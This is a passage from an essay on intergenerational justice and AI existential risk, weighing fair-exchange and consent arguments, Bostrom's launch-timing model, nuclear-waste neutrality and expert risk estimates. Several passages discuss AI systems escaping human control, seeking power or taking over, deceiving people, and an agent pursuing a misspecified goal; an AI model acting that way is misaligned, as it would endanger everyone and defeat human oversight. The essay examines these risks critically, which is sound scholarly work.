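A rights-based view has to explain what the right covers. Meyer and colleagues discuss a defence by the legal philosopher John Oberdiek, who argues that imposing a risk on a person closes off previously safe options and so reduces her autonomy. They find this persuasive for some risks, such as a changing climate that makes a family's land unsafe to live on. But they doubt that a tiny risk reduces a person's autonomy if she could never be aware of it. They add that a well-qualified job applicant raises every other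 applicant's risk of failure, and it would be bizarre to say that she infringes their rights. A general right against all risk, as in premise 1, therefore looks too broad.

Someone who rejects the general right can still accept that some claims do not come from exchange. A narrower right that covers only primary interests would be enough to support the argument for outright failure. Meyer and colleagues cite the legal philosopher Stephen Perry's list of these interests, which includes life, health, dignity, bodily integrity and autonomy. An AI catastrophe would threaten nearly everything on the list.

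The argument also holds if no catastrophe occurs. Meyer and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which someone points a gun at another person and pulls the trigger, and neither of them knows whether it is loaded. The gun doesn't fire. The act still seems wrong, and arguably would be even if the other person never noticed. If so, Anna could wrong Dora by gambling with her life even if Dora lives safely to ninety.

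But premise 2 is too strong, because something other than an exchange may also override the right. Steigleder, for example, weighs the rights of the two sides without any exchange. Meyer and colleagues allow for "wrongless harmdoing", in which an act harms some people but prevents worse harm to others. Their example is a climate-cooling scheme that protects most regions but damages a few. An AI developer could similarly argue that her systems will prevent pandemics.

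The developer would then have to show that the benefit is likely, that there is no safer way to get it, and that it is large enough to weigh against an irreversible danger. Meyer and colleagues think that pervasive and irreversible risks probably deserve different treatment from isolated, recoverable ones. If the exchange fails, the developer therefore bears a heavy burden of justification, but she may still be able to meet it.

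### How much can Anna foresee?

According to premise 5, present developers are responsible for dangers that may be centuries away. Ekeli holds that people are responsible for an act only if they could have foreseen that it might harm others or put them at risk. Foreseeing harm does not require certainty, or even a numerical probability. Someone who speeds past a school knows she could hit a child, and she is reckless even if she doesn't. Ignorance excuses a person only if she could not have avoided it. Ekeli also assumes that the timing of a harm makes no moral difference in itself, so a foreseeable leak of radioactive waste matters as much in several thousand years as in ten.

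But we can't foresee much about distant people, including what technology they will have or what most of their interests will be. Oil may be worthless to them if solar energy becomes cheap enough. Ekeli thinks it is fairly safe to assume, however, that they will need food, water, air, shelter and sleep. He therefore proposes a norm: when scientifically based scenarios indicate that an activity threatens future people's ability to meet these physical needs, we should abandon the activity, make the harm less likely, or set aside resources and knowledge to help them cope. Other considerations can outweigh this norm, for instance when present people cannot otherwise meet the same needs.

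AI developers can hardly claim they were unaware of the risk, since prominent researchers have publicly described how AI systems might escape control. It is less clear whether those descriptions meet Ekeli's standard. He requires scenarios based on scientific assessments that others can examine and criticise, and experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is.

Ekeli considers three ways to act when experts disagree and finds serious difficulties in all of them. One is the forum already described. Another is to wait for better evidence, but by then the damage may be irreversible. The third is to prepare for something worse than any of the competing theories predicts, as the philosopher Dagfinn Føllesdal recommended in 1979 for research on recombinant DNA. This puts the burden of proof on those who call a technology safe, but it could also mean giving up large benefits because of the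 most pessimistic forecast available.

He is more definite that we can't assume future people will invent a remedy. Nobody knows how fast technology will develop or in what direction, so he calls it equally a fallacy to assume that they will or that they won't. His point also applies to developers who expect later AI systems to solve the safety problems of present ones.

### Who is exposed to an AI catastrophe?

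Extinction kills the people alive when it happens, so it kills Dora only if it happens during her lifetime. If it happens before her birth, she never exists. Her column in the ledger is then blank, rather than a zero or a loss of 1, because there is no person whose advantage the system could serve or fail to serve. Hansson's test therefore does not apply to people whom extinction prevents from being born, even if there would have been trillions of them. Ekeli's norm has a similar gap, because people who never exist have no unmet needs. Hansson's test does apply to those who die, and some of them may be Anna's contemporaries, who can object to what she is doing now.

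Collapse exposes the survivors and their descendants to risk for as long as the damage lasts. Ekeli's norm fits them well, since they may be short of food and clean water. Hansson's test is harder to apply because most of the descendants would never have existed without the collapse, so "her advantage" could mean at least three things.

The first compares a survivor's life with her never having existed. If her life is worth living, neither the inherited benefit nor the risk then counts. The second compares her prospects with a fixed level that everyone is owed, so the system benefits her only if it gives her more than that. The third compares her with whoever would have been born in 2200 if Anna had been more careful. This last approach is related to Rahul Kumar's answer to the non-identity problem, which depends on what people in a given position could reasonably object to.

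The third comparison restores the original numbers, since the risk of 1 and the benefit of 4 can describe the position of someone born in 2200, whoever that turns out to be. But it also changes the test, because Hansson wanted a justification for exposing Ms Smith in particular. A position that anyone might occupy is closer to the interchangeable carrier of gains and losses he was trying to avoid. The fixed level keeps the focus on the particular person, but someone has to say what the level is and why people are owed it.

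Timing makes the problem less severe in some cases. Suppose that an AI system built in the 2030s contains a hidden flaw and fails in 2230, when Dora is thirty. She would have existed whether or not it failed that year, so the failure leaves her worse off than she would have been. But the fair-exchange test is supposed to judge the decision to build the system, and it is harder for her to complain about that decision because it may have been among the causes of her birth.

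A lasting bad order puts every generation born under it at risk, though not equally. If a small group rules by means of AI, its descendants may live very well while everyone else's descendants have to obey them. This resembles Hansson's society of two classes, which his fourth rule allows but his final rule forbids. If the ruled majority were healthy and well fed, Ekeli's norm about physical needs would not protect them, although he elsewhere counts autonomy among people's vital interests.

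Such an order might also be dangerous to leave. Meyer and colleagues describe a similar problem in climate engineering. One generation could cool the earth by injecting gases into the stratosphere, but the carbon dioxide would remain in the air. Temperatures could rise abruptly if a later generation stopped the injections, so that generation would have to continue a policy it never chose. Similarly, people who depended on AI to run their farms and hospitals could be unable to switch it off without endangering themselves. Their material benefits could outweigh the risks by any calculation, but they would have lost the influence that Hansson requires for a fair exchange, and their children would be born without it.

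## Who would be harmed if an AI catastrophe came soon?

People born after an AI's developers have died are the hardest to protect with a test based on fair exchange of risks, but they may not be typical victims. If AI kills most of humanity within a few years, nearly all the victims will be people alive now, who can vote, sue and protest. How much the problem concerns future generations therefore depends partly on when a catastrophe would happen.

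### When might it happen?

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario "AI 2027", moved its forecast dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. Such an AI would be so good that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, gave a superhuman AI researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

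The main reason for the change was a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. It guessed that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Nine days after the update, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported experts' view that AI far more capable than people may arrive as soon as 2027.

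Others expect it later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Some people probably expect it later still. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave even odds that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median member of the public named 2037. That milestone is much easier than replacing every researcher. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the past 18 months of progress and found that experts had expected slower progress than occurred, while the heads of AI companies had been only a little too optimistic.

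None of these dates is the date of a catastrophe. Mowshowitz distinguishes between when AI gains some ability, when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and when people die. Humans could lose control in 2028, and the deaths might come much later or not at all.

### How many of the victims are already alive?

The world's median age is a little over 30, according to the 2024 United Nations figures used in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper on when to launch advanced AI (Bostrom, 2026). So about half of the world's eight billion people are 30 or younger. If they are spread evenly over those ages, each year of birth accounts for about 130 million people, or 1.7% of the world's population. If the mix of ages stays the same and a catastrophe in 2031 kills people of every age at the same rate, only the victims under five will be people who did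 not exist in 2026.

| Catastrophe in | Victims born after 2026 | Victims already alive in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 8% | 92% |
| 15 years | 25% | 75% |
| 30 years | 50% | 50% |

The share of those harmed who are alive today starts at 100% and falls the later the catastrophe happens. New people are born, and about 170,000 people die every day, so many of those alive now will die of something else first. Falling birth rates will probably make the population older, so the true shares after 15 and 30 years should be somewhat higher than estimated.

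These are shares of the people killed. Extinction in either 2031 or 2056 would also prevent every later generation from existing. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), Olle Häggström cites a conservative estimate by Bostrom that 10 million billion people could still live on Earth. Today's eight billion are fewer than one in a million of that number. If extinction came at the earlier date, most of the people killed would be the developers' contemporaries, but the number of people who never live would be almost the same.

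If an AI catastrophe created a lasting bad political order, the number of people harmed would depend more on how long it lasted than on when it began. If a small group used AI to seize power in 2031 and its successors kept it for 300 years, about 40 billion people would be born under their rule at the present birth rate, five times as many as were alive when it began.

### Bostrom's patient

If most victims of an early catastrophe are alive now, so are many of the people who would benefit if AI went well. Bostrom argues that people alive today might reasonably accept a very large risk. He compares launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to heart surgery. A patient with severe coronary disease may die on the operating table, but will die within months without the operation. Everyone alive today is in a similar position over a longer period, because ageing and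 disease will kill them and superintelligence might cure both.

His simplest model compares launching at once with never launching. People now have about 40 years left on average. If AI kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% of people would die each year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately. Launching raises life expectancy if

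(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%. Almost all of that tolerance comes from the assumption about ageing. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting could make the launch safer, but people would go on dying in the meantime, at a rate that Bostrom sets at 2.5% a year. Suppose an immediate launch carries a 20% risk of extinction and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. A year's wait lowers the risk by two percentage points, but ordinary deaths during that year roughly cancel the gain, so the best delay is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years. Under Bostrom's formula, the best time to launch in both cases is when the risk has fallen to about 19%.

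Further refinements change the 9.4-year delay. If people care 3% less about each additional year into the future, it becomes 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, it drops to 6.7 years, and if extra years matter less to people the more they already have, it rises to 8.4. In a more elaborate version, safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. The best plan is then often to build the system quickly and pause for months or a few years before deploying it. Bostrom adds that his models do not by themselves support any policy, partly because a badly managed pause could push the work into secret or military programmes.

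### Leaving out the unborn

Bostrom counts only people who already exist and leaves the interests of possible future people to later work. Even after a wait of only 9.4 years, about 16% of the people exposed to the launch would have been born since the decision, and his formula includes none of them.

In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the online forum LessWrong, Oliver Habryka compares this perspective to that of someone who will kill any number of others to avoid his own death. He adds that every earlier generation could have used the same reasoning to stake everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and that if one had, the people alive today might never have existed. Bostrom answers that he does not endorse the perspective as the whole truth, but thinks it is worth working out what follows from one part of a complicated ethics. They also disagree about how governments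 treat future generations. Habryka cites plans to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years. Bostrom replies that governments spend far less on such things than on amenities for present citizens.

Another commenter's objection is stronger because it accepts Bostrom's model. With a 20% starting risk, launching after eight months gives people a life expectancy of 1,120 years. The commenter considered what would happen if they gave up a tenth of this for the sake of later generations. They would still expect to live 1,008 years, but the launch would wait 11 years, and by then the risk would be about 6%. So even a modest concern for people like Dora would justify a much longer delay.

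### Old and young

Even if only existing people count, the best launch date is not the same for all of them. Bostrom acknowledges that the old and the sick should want an earlier launch than the young and healthy. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year. Under his basic formula, the best launch date for a man who can expect ten more years of life is four months away, when the risk is 48%, while for a woman who can expect sixty more years it is 12.7 years away, when the risk is 13%.

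| Life expectancy with a launch after | 4 months | 12.7 years |
|---|---|---|
| Man with 10 years left | about 700 years | about 350 years |
| Woman with 60 years left | about 720 years | about 1,000 years |

With an early launch, she would lose nearly 300 years compared with the later one. That makes it worse for her than an available alternative, as driving without speed limiters was. It seems to work to her advantage because both of them would gain from either launch compared with none.

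A younger person may prefer to wait for safer AI, but an older person loses more by waiting. Bostrom thinks that giving priority to the worse off favours the older person, who has less time left and cannot wait for better odds. Someone who believes that a person has had a full life by about seventy would favour the younger person instead. Bostrom rejects that belief because the last years of life are often poor only due to illnesses that AI might cure.

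But the two losses differ in kind, because only an early launch imposes a risk. If the launch waits, the man faces the same background risk of dying as before. If it goes ahead early, someone raises the woman's chance of dying that year from under 2% to about half. LessWrong commenters argued over whether this distinction matters. One said that a government that blocks AI research harms the sick as surely as a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating. Another replied that the disease kills them, and that people have no right to the discoveries scientists might have made. The gunman comparison has some force against a ban that forcibly stops a cure on its way to a patient, but less against a developer's decision to wait, particularly when the cure may not work and the attempt could kill other people.

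Bostrom's old man might also be cured without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that such progress against ageing could justify a much longer wait, but a commenter complained that he never estimates how likely it is. If it is at all likely, launching early exposes the woman to an unnecessary risk.

### Owners and everyone else

Bostrom expects poor people to want an earlier launch as well, because they have less to lose and more to gain. This holds only if they receive the benefits. He notes that those who take part in a successful launch might gain disproportionate profits and glory, but he doesn't discuss the subject further.

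One LessWrong commenter imagined that only 3,000 billionaires get to live 1,400 years, which would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to about 40.0005. The exchange is unfair even with a less extreme division. Suppose everyone has 40 years left today, and that people who own shares in AI companies get the full 1,400 years while everyone else gets 20 extra years. At a 40% risk of extinction, an owner's life expectancy rises to 840 years while everyone else's falls to 36, so the launch fails even the weak requirement that each exposed person should benefit. At a 20% risk it meets that requirement, since people without shares go from 40 years to 48. But owners go to 1,120, and Hansson rejected a society with two classes of workers because of the same kind of inequality.

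Another commenter raised a similar objection to the 97% figure. A 97% chance that everyone dies gives the same average lifespan as certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years, which almost everyone would find abhorrent. Bostrom replied that he had never called a 97% risk acceptable, only shown that life expectancy would rise. He added that many people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. His reply is fair, and it means nobody can use the simple model to argue that a launch would be just.

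Owners might reduce the inequality by guaranteeing everyone access to the treatments. But the guarantee would have to remain in force after the launch, and another commenter fears that whoever controls a superintelligence could rule everyone else permanently. People without shares would then depend on the goodwill of owners they could no longer vote out or sue.

### The driver is in the taxi too

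Developers can say that they will die in any extinction they cause. Does this make the exchange fair?

Häggström begins his 2025 paper with a taxi ride. A passenger is travelling with two of their closest relatives when a canal bridge ahead starts to lift, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Success would save five minutes, but there is a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four of them. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to release GPT-5. He sees three main differences, and he thinks each gives Altman more reason for restraint. Nobody knows the probability of disaster from an AI model, far more lives are at stake, and the driver, unlike Altman, asked first.

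Being in the car gives the driver a reason to judge the gap carefully, but it gives his passengers nothing in return for their risk. Anna may endanger Ben on the road because Ben may endanger her. A nurse in Lagos cannot expose an AI company's staff to a risk of extinction comparable to the one they impose on her, and permission to build dangerous AI is worth as little to her as permission to drive is to Carla. The developers share her danger, but only they chose it. The risk between rival AI companies may well be reciprocal, since each could cause a disaster that kills the other's staff, but this gives them no right to endanger everyone else, just as two reckless drivers who endanger each other equally gain no right to endanger pedestrians.

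A developer's willingness to take the risk does not show that it is reasonable for other people. He may think disaster less likely than they do, expect to gain more from success, or accept a higher chance of extinction. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest chance a person would accept a "Faust parameter". In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, Häggström suspects that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, is driven more by glory and ambition than by money. If so, sharing the danger might restrain him less than it would someone who wanted only to stay alive.

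The taxi comparison is unfair in one respect, because saving five minutes is a trivial gain and curing ageing would not be. Suppose instead that one passenger is bleeding to death and the hospital is across the canal. Jumping the canal could then be the best choice for him, as surgery is for Bostrom's patient. But it would still endanger the uninjured passengers, and the driver would still have to ask them.

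### Whose consent?

Häggström accepts that the medical rule of informed consent cannot simply be extended to large engineering projects. Giving each of eight billion people a veto would lead to Hansson's stalemate, but without vetoes, some people would bear a risk they had refused. He calls for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his reply to Bostrom, he says this requires consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population.

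He also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and guesses that most people would think it mad to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. A survey could test this guess. Jan Kulveit made a related criticism on LessWrong, that in Bostrom's surgery analogy a social planner, not the patient, decides when to operate. Bostrom answered that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform whoever decides. This is a reasonable defence of the calculation, but it does not help people if AI developers have already begun without their consent.

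A majority vote would bring the exchange closer to Hansson's condition of equal influence, but it would not guarantee fair shares. People who expected to get the 1,400 years could outvote those who expected 20. A vote in the United States, where several of the leading companies are based, would also leave out most of the people at risk.

Even a worldwide vote would exclude many of the people with the most to lose. If people are spread evenly over the younger ages, about 30% of the world's population is under 18. Most of these children have longer to live than any voter, so they have the most reason to want a delay. A quarter of the victims of a catastrophe in 2041 would be people who have not been born yet, so they could not take part in a vote held today even if there were no minimum voting age.

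## Is AI risk comparable with the risks each generation passes on?

An AI developer might defend putting unborn people at risk without their permission by pointing out that no generation has ever asked for such permission. Earlier generations passed on nuclear weapons and a warming climate, so AI would be one more danger, but not a new kind of danger. *my thoughts on ai safety*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, says a case for unforeseen catastrophe can be made about many technologies. For example, synthetic biology might kill everyone, and universal literacy and low child mortality may already have condemned humanity to dwindle away. The writer thinks that a species too afraid of such outcomes to invent anything would probably be wasting its time in the universe.

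There is even a precedent for risking everyone at once. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them found this very unlikely, but as Häggström recounts, their report ended by calling for further work. The project went ahead with the test anyway. Häggström sees a similar pattern in OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023, when the company wrote that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources, and that more research was needed.

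AI is not the first human-made danger that could end humanity, but it differs from what people feared for most of history. In Intergenerational Justice Review's *Existential and unknown risks for future generations (II)* (2022), the editors contrast the natural, familiar dangers of earlier ages with AI, which is human-made and largely unknown. They compare AI's developers to a crew sailing into the Bermuda Triangle that knows ships have vanished there but not why. A common practice can still be unfair. In the same issue, Koesling and Bozzaro argue that people who make antibiotics less effective are unjustly making later patients vulnerable again to infections that medicine had learned to cure.

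Besides precedent, the defence therefore needs a standard for how much danger the living may add, and a debate about nuclear waste produced one.

### The ore in the ground and the man on the track

In *Conflicting Views on a Neutrality Criterion for Radioactive Waste Management*, the editors call a policy neutral if it leaves future people facing no more risk than if nobody had produced the waste. A policy that meets this criterion avoids the problem of exchange because it imposes no added risk on future people, so they need nothing in return. The editors also give a more general version, on which a policy is neutral if it preserves equal opportunity across generations. The two contributors, Thomas Cochran and David Bodde, both accept the criterion but disagree about how to apply it.

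Cochran compares the waste with the uranium ore it came from. The ore would have exposed people to some radiation even if it had never been mined, and he holds that the whole nuclear industry, from mining to disposal, should leave future people with about that much danger and no more. He imagines a machine that turns waste into an exact copy of the ore and puts it in the same kind of rock. Nobody would need to model the next 100,000 years, because two identical deposits in identical surroundings should behave the same way. Real waste is much more toxic than ore at first, so a repository has to perform best in its first 2,000 years or so.

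Cochran leaves the benefits of nuclear power out of the calculation, although supporters of the industry argued that reactors would enrich later societies by more than the waste would harm them. He replies that this trades benefits now against harm later, and that nobody can ask future people whether they like the trade. For the same reason, he rejects the US Environmental Protection Agency's suggestion that the risks people accept today could set the limit for everyone later. He thinks the least unfair course is for each generation to try to leave the earth as it found it.

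Bodde thinks this considers the waste too much in isolation. If a man smoking on a railway line doesn't notice an express train coming, anyone who sees him should warn him about the train before the cigarette, though both could shorten his life. Bodde compares the train to carbon dioxide, which he considered the more urgent danger. Coal was the likely substitute for oil and gas, it releases 75% more carbon dioxide than gas for the same energy, and he expected the effects within fifty to two hundred years, long before most of the danger from waste. He would accept waste whose hazards are no worse than those of other technologies, and would divide money and attention among dangers according to how large and how near they are. He also points out that engineers can always make a barrier thicker, so a standard based only on waste gives them no natural place to stop.

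Cochran and Bodde could agree on how many people each option would kill and still disagree about the repository, because they compare it with different baselines. As an invented example, suppose the unmined ore would kill 10 people over the next 10,000 years, a repository would kill 40, and burning coal in place of the uranium would kill 1,000. Cochran would reject the repository because 40 is more than 10. Bodde would probably accept it because 40 is far less than 1,000.

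Cochran's baseline could lead a country to give up reactors and burn coal, which would leave the same future people worse off. Bodde's is easy to abuse, because almost any hazard looks small beside a large enough one. A landlord can't excuse a gas leak by pointing out that the stairs are more dangerous. Bodde's coal example avoids this objection only because coal was the realistic alternative to uranium, rather than an unrelated hazard.

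### The numbers, and what they measure

To apply any of this to AI, one needs estimates, and the available ones measure different things over different periods.

The best evidence concerns nature. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. If the yearly rate of extinction is a constant *μ*, the chance of surviving *t* years is

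e^(−*μt*).

If the extinction rate were 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 the chance would be one in ten, so the true rate is probably lower still. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the probable upper limit to 1 in 870,000.

Only survivors can do this calculation, which may bias the limits. In the simplest model of that bias, the limits rise by less than a factor of two, and they are badly wrong only if intelligent observers had almost no chance of appearing early. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) relays a caution from the risk researcher Seth Baum that modern civilisation may be more fragile than the foragers who survived earlier disasters. The limits also do not cover any danger that people have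 created.

Estimates of those dangers rest mostly on judgment. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the total chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. By existential catastrophe he meant human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential. None of his estimates had changed much by February 2024, when he reviewed the risks in a talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, the risk from nuclear war had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and developments in AI and pandemics had not clearly raised or lowered the risk from either.

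His figure for nuclear war is only one in 1,000 because he knew of no scientific account of how a war with present arsenals would kill everybody. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give a much looser illustration. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, over four times the loosest limit on natural extinction risk. A nuclear war could also do enormous harm without causing extinction. One team of climate modellers whose work ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins review estimates that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, though another team expects less soot and milder effects.

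In the newest large survey of AI experts, the bar for catastrophe is much lower. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 specialists from September to November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The specialists rated 24 kinds of AI risk over a five-year period. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing such an outcome if companies and governments took no new precautions. The highest figure was for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as designing weapons or deceiving people.

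| Danger | What counts | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All natural causes | Extinction | 1 year | Almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 |
| Nuclear war | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 1 in 1,000 |
| Pandemics | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 1 in 30 |
| AI with aims its makers did not intend | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 1 in 10 |
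| AI, survey of researchers in 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe loss of power | No limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities, Delphi study | A million deaths, $100 billion or similar | 5 years | 21.5% |

The last column is misleading without the other two because the sources measure different outcomes. Covid may have killed more than 25 million people, by the figure Ord uses, which is more than 25 times the Delphi study's threshold for a catastrophe. Yet Ord says it was not an existential risk, and it falls short of the 100 million deaths that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum require. Adding up the 24 Delphi figures would not give a total for AI either, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the chance of at least one catastrophe and the outcomes are probably correlated.

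The 2023 survey is closer to Ord's question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that it asked 1,321 AI researchers about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Prominent individuals have given higher estimates. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Yoshua Bengio gave a 20% chance of catastrophe, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave a 10–25% chance of something going very badly wrong for human civilisation. Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) records two higher estimates, both for extinction. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance at about 50%, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years unless governments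 regulate AI or developers slow down together.

### Are the AI figures unfounded?

These numbers may be too high. Many people who study AI risk chose the subject because it worried them, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that those who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their peers. Their panel knew the subject but had no record of accurate forecasting. Participants in forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, although an event had to kill about 800 million people to count. Forecasters in one tournament gave roughly a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction this century.

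Agreement among estimates may also prove little if people copy each other. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which researchers asked 241 language models the 2023 question. The models had probably absorbed the expert polls in training, so their answer is no new evidence. Human experts read the polls too, so their estimates may also be partly copied.

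In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) disputes the reasoning behind the numbers. He argues that the usefulness of power for almost any goal shows much less than people who fear an AI takeover suppose. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone who predicts catastrophe has to show that AI systems would want power so much, and care about people so little, that they would disempower all of humanity to get it.

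Thorstad accepts that developers will often fail to give systems exactly the goals they intended. In one experiment, a program trained to open chests with keys went on to collect keys and ignore the chests. But misalignment can be harmless, as in a system that values green tea slightly too much. Thorstad thinks the known failures are far too mild to support the prediction, and that many come from very simple programs. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

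The bank robber example is a good argument against treating takeover as the default. The conversation with GPT-4o is weaker, because a system's answer to a question about morality is limited evidence of what it would do with real power. If his criticism succeeds, it removes one argument for a high probability of takeover but doesn't show that the probability is low. It also doesn't address dangers that don't require an AI that seeks power. A terrorist could use AI to design a pathogen, and a small group could use it to hold on to power. The Delphi panel put the chance of catastrophe at 21% for weapons and cyberattacks and 18% for the concentration of power.

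ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins say that Ord's estimates must involve some guesswork, and Ord claims only that they are the right order of magnitude. That is a reason to try several estimates of AI risk in any comparison and see whether the conclusion changes.

### Three baselines for AI

Over a century, the loosest upper limit on natural risk is about 0.7%, and the probable limit is about 0.1%. Ord's 10% for AI is at least fourteen times the natural risk. The tournament forecasters' 3% is more than four times the loosest limit, and the true natural risk may be far below that limit. Anyone who claims that AI is no riskier than nature has to put the risk from AI below almost every estimate in the literature.

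Even that would not make AI neutral. Cochran's comparison works because miners take the ore out of the ground, so the waste replaces a danger that later people would otherwise have faced. Training an AI system doesn't remove any natural risk, so if AI were exactly as dangerous as all natural causes together, it would double the total. Cochran could also have the ore measured, whereas AI risk has no natural counterpart to compare it with.

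The defence looks better when AI is compared with the dangers we inherited, because these include nuclear weapons. Present people also inherited much of the carbon dioxide now in the air, and Ord puts the combined risk from the two at one in 500 over a century. His figure for AI, one in ten, is fifty times as large. If the inheritance also includes the knowledge needed to engineer a pandemic, the total rises to about 3.5%, roughly the tournament figure for AI. A defender can therefore claim that the inherited risks and the risk from AI are about equal, but only by combining two sets of guesses, the tournament's lower figure for AI and Ord's higher figure for pandemics.

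Even if AI risk were only equal to the risks the living inherited, that would do little to justify passing it on. Whatever the living owe in return for their inheritance, a man who inherits a field with a landmine in it gains no right to bury a second one for his daughter. Suppose that each generation may add as much danger as it received. Starting from one in 500, the total would double every generation and pass 12% after six, though each generation could say that it had only done what the last one did. Bodde's rule about attention doesn't support the defence either. He wanted people to deal first with the largest and nearest danger, and some forecasters expect superhuman AI within a few years, so that danger may now be AI.

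**The dangers later people would face without AI.** This is closest to what neutrality means, and it is the only baseline of the three that gives AI credit for making other things safer. If Ord's total is one in six and AI accounts for one in ten, the remaining dangers come to about 7.4%, treating them as independent of AI. Let *a* be the risk from AI and *b* the risk from everything else once AI exists. Later people are no worse off if

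(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) ≥ 1 − 0.074.

| Risk from AI over a century | Share of all other risk that AI would have to remove |
|---|---|
| 2% | About a quarter |
| 3% | About two fifths |
| 5% | About two thirds |
| 10% | More than all of it |

On Ord's estimate of the risk from AI, AI fails this test even if it removes every other danger. If the risk were 2%, it might pass. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson gave about a 2% chance that the race to build AI would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity. Even without AI, he put the risk of existential catastrophe this century well above 2%. Someone with those beliefs can reasonably think AI is roughly neutral or better, and he favoured continuing with extreme caution. But AI may also increase some of the other dangers. Ord warns that language models could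 help more people learn how to make and release dangerous pathogens.

The meaning of "without AI" is also unclear. A company may say that later people would face nearly the same danger if it closed, because its rivals would build the same systems anyway. Five companies could each say this truthfully, and each would then count as leaving later people no worse off, even though the five together produced the whole risk. Cochran avoided this problem by judging the entire industry against the ore, and the AI industry should also be judged as a whole.

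The alternative to carrying on as usual might also be safer AI rather than no AI. When the Delphi experts assumed that companies and governments would take cost-effective precautions, their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. By these estimates, carrying on as usual nearly doubles the chance. Developers who do so impose a risk that they could have avoided at what the experts were told to regard as a reasonable cost.

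### Two per cent, again and again

Someone may drop neutrality and name a risk worth taking. Aaronson did this with his Faust parameter, saying he might accept up to a 2% chance of existential catastrophe in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. The figure described the risk he might be willing to accept, though some readers took it for his estimate of the danger from AI. He gave that estimate, also about 2%, only afterwards.

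Häggström declines to name a figure of his own but warns against using such a number to approve products. If a 2% risk is acceptable for one new model, it is presumably acceptable for the next, and for every new model from a rival company. The chance of surviving *n* releases is then 0.98 to the power *n*.

| Releases | Chance that humanity survives them all |
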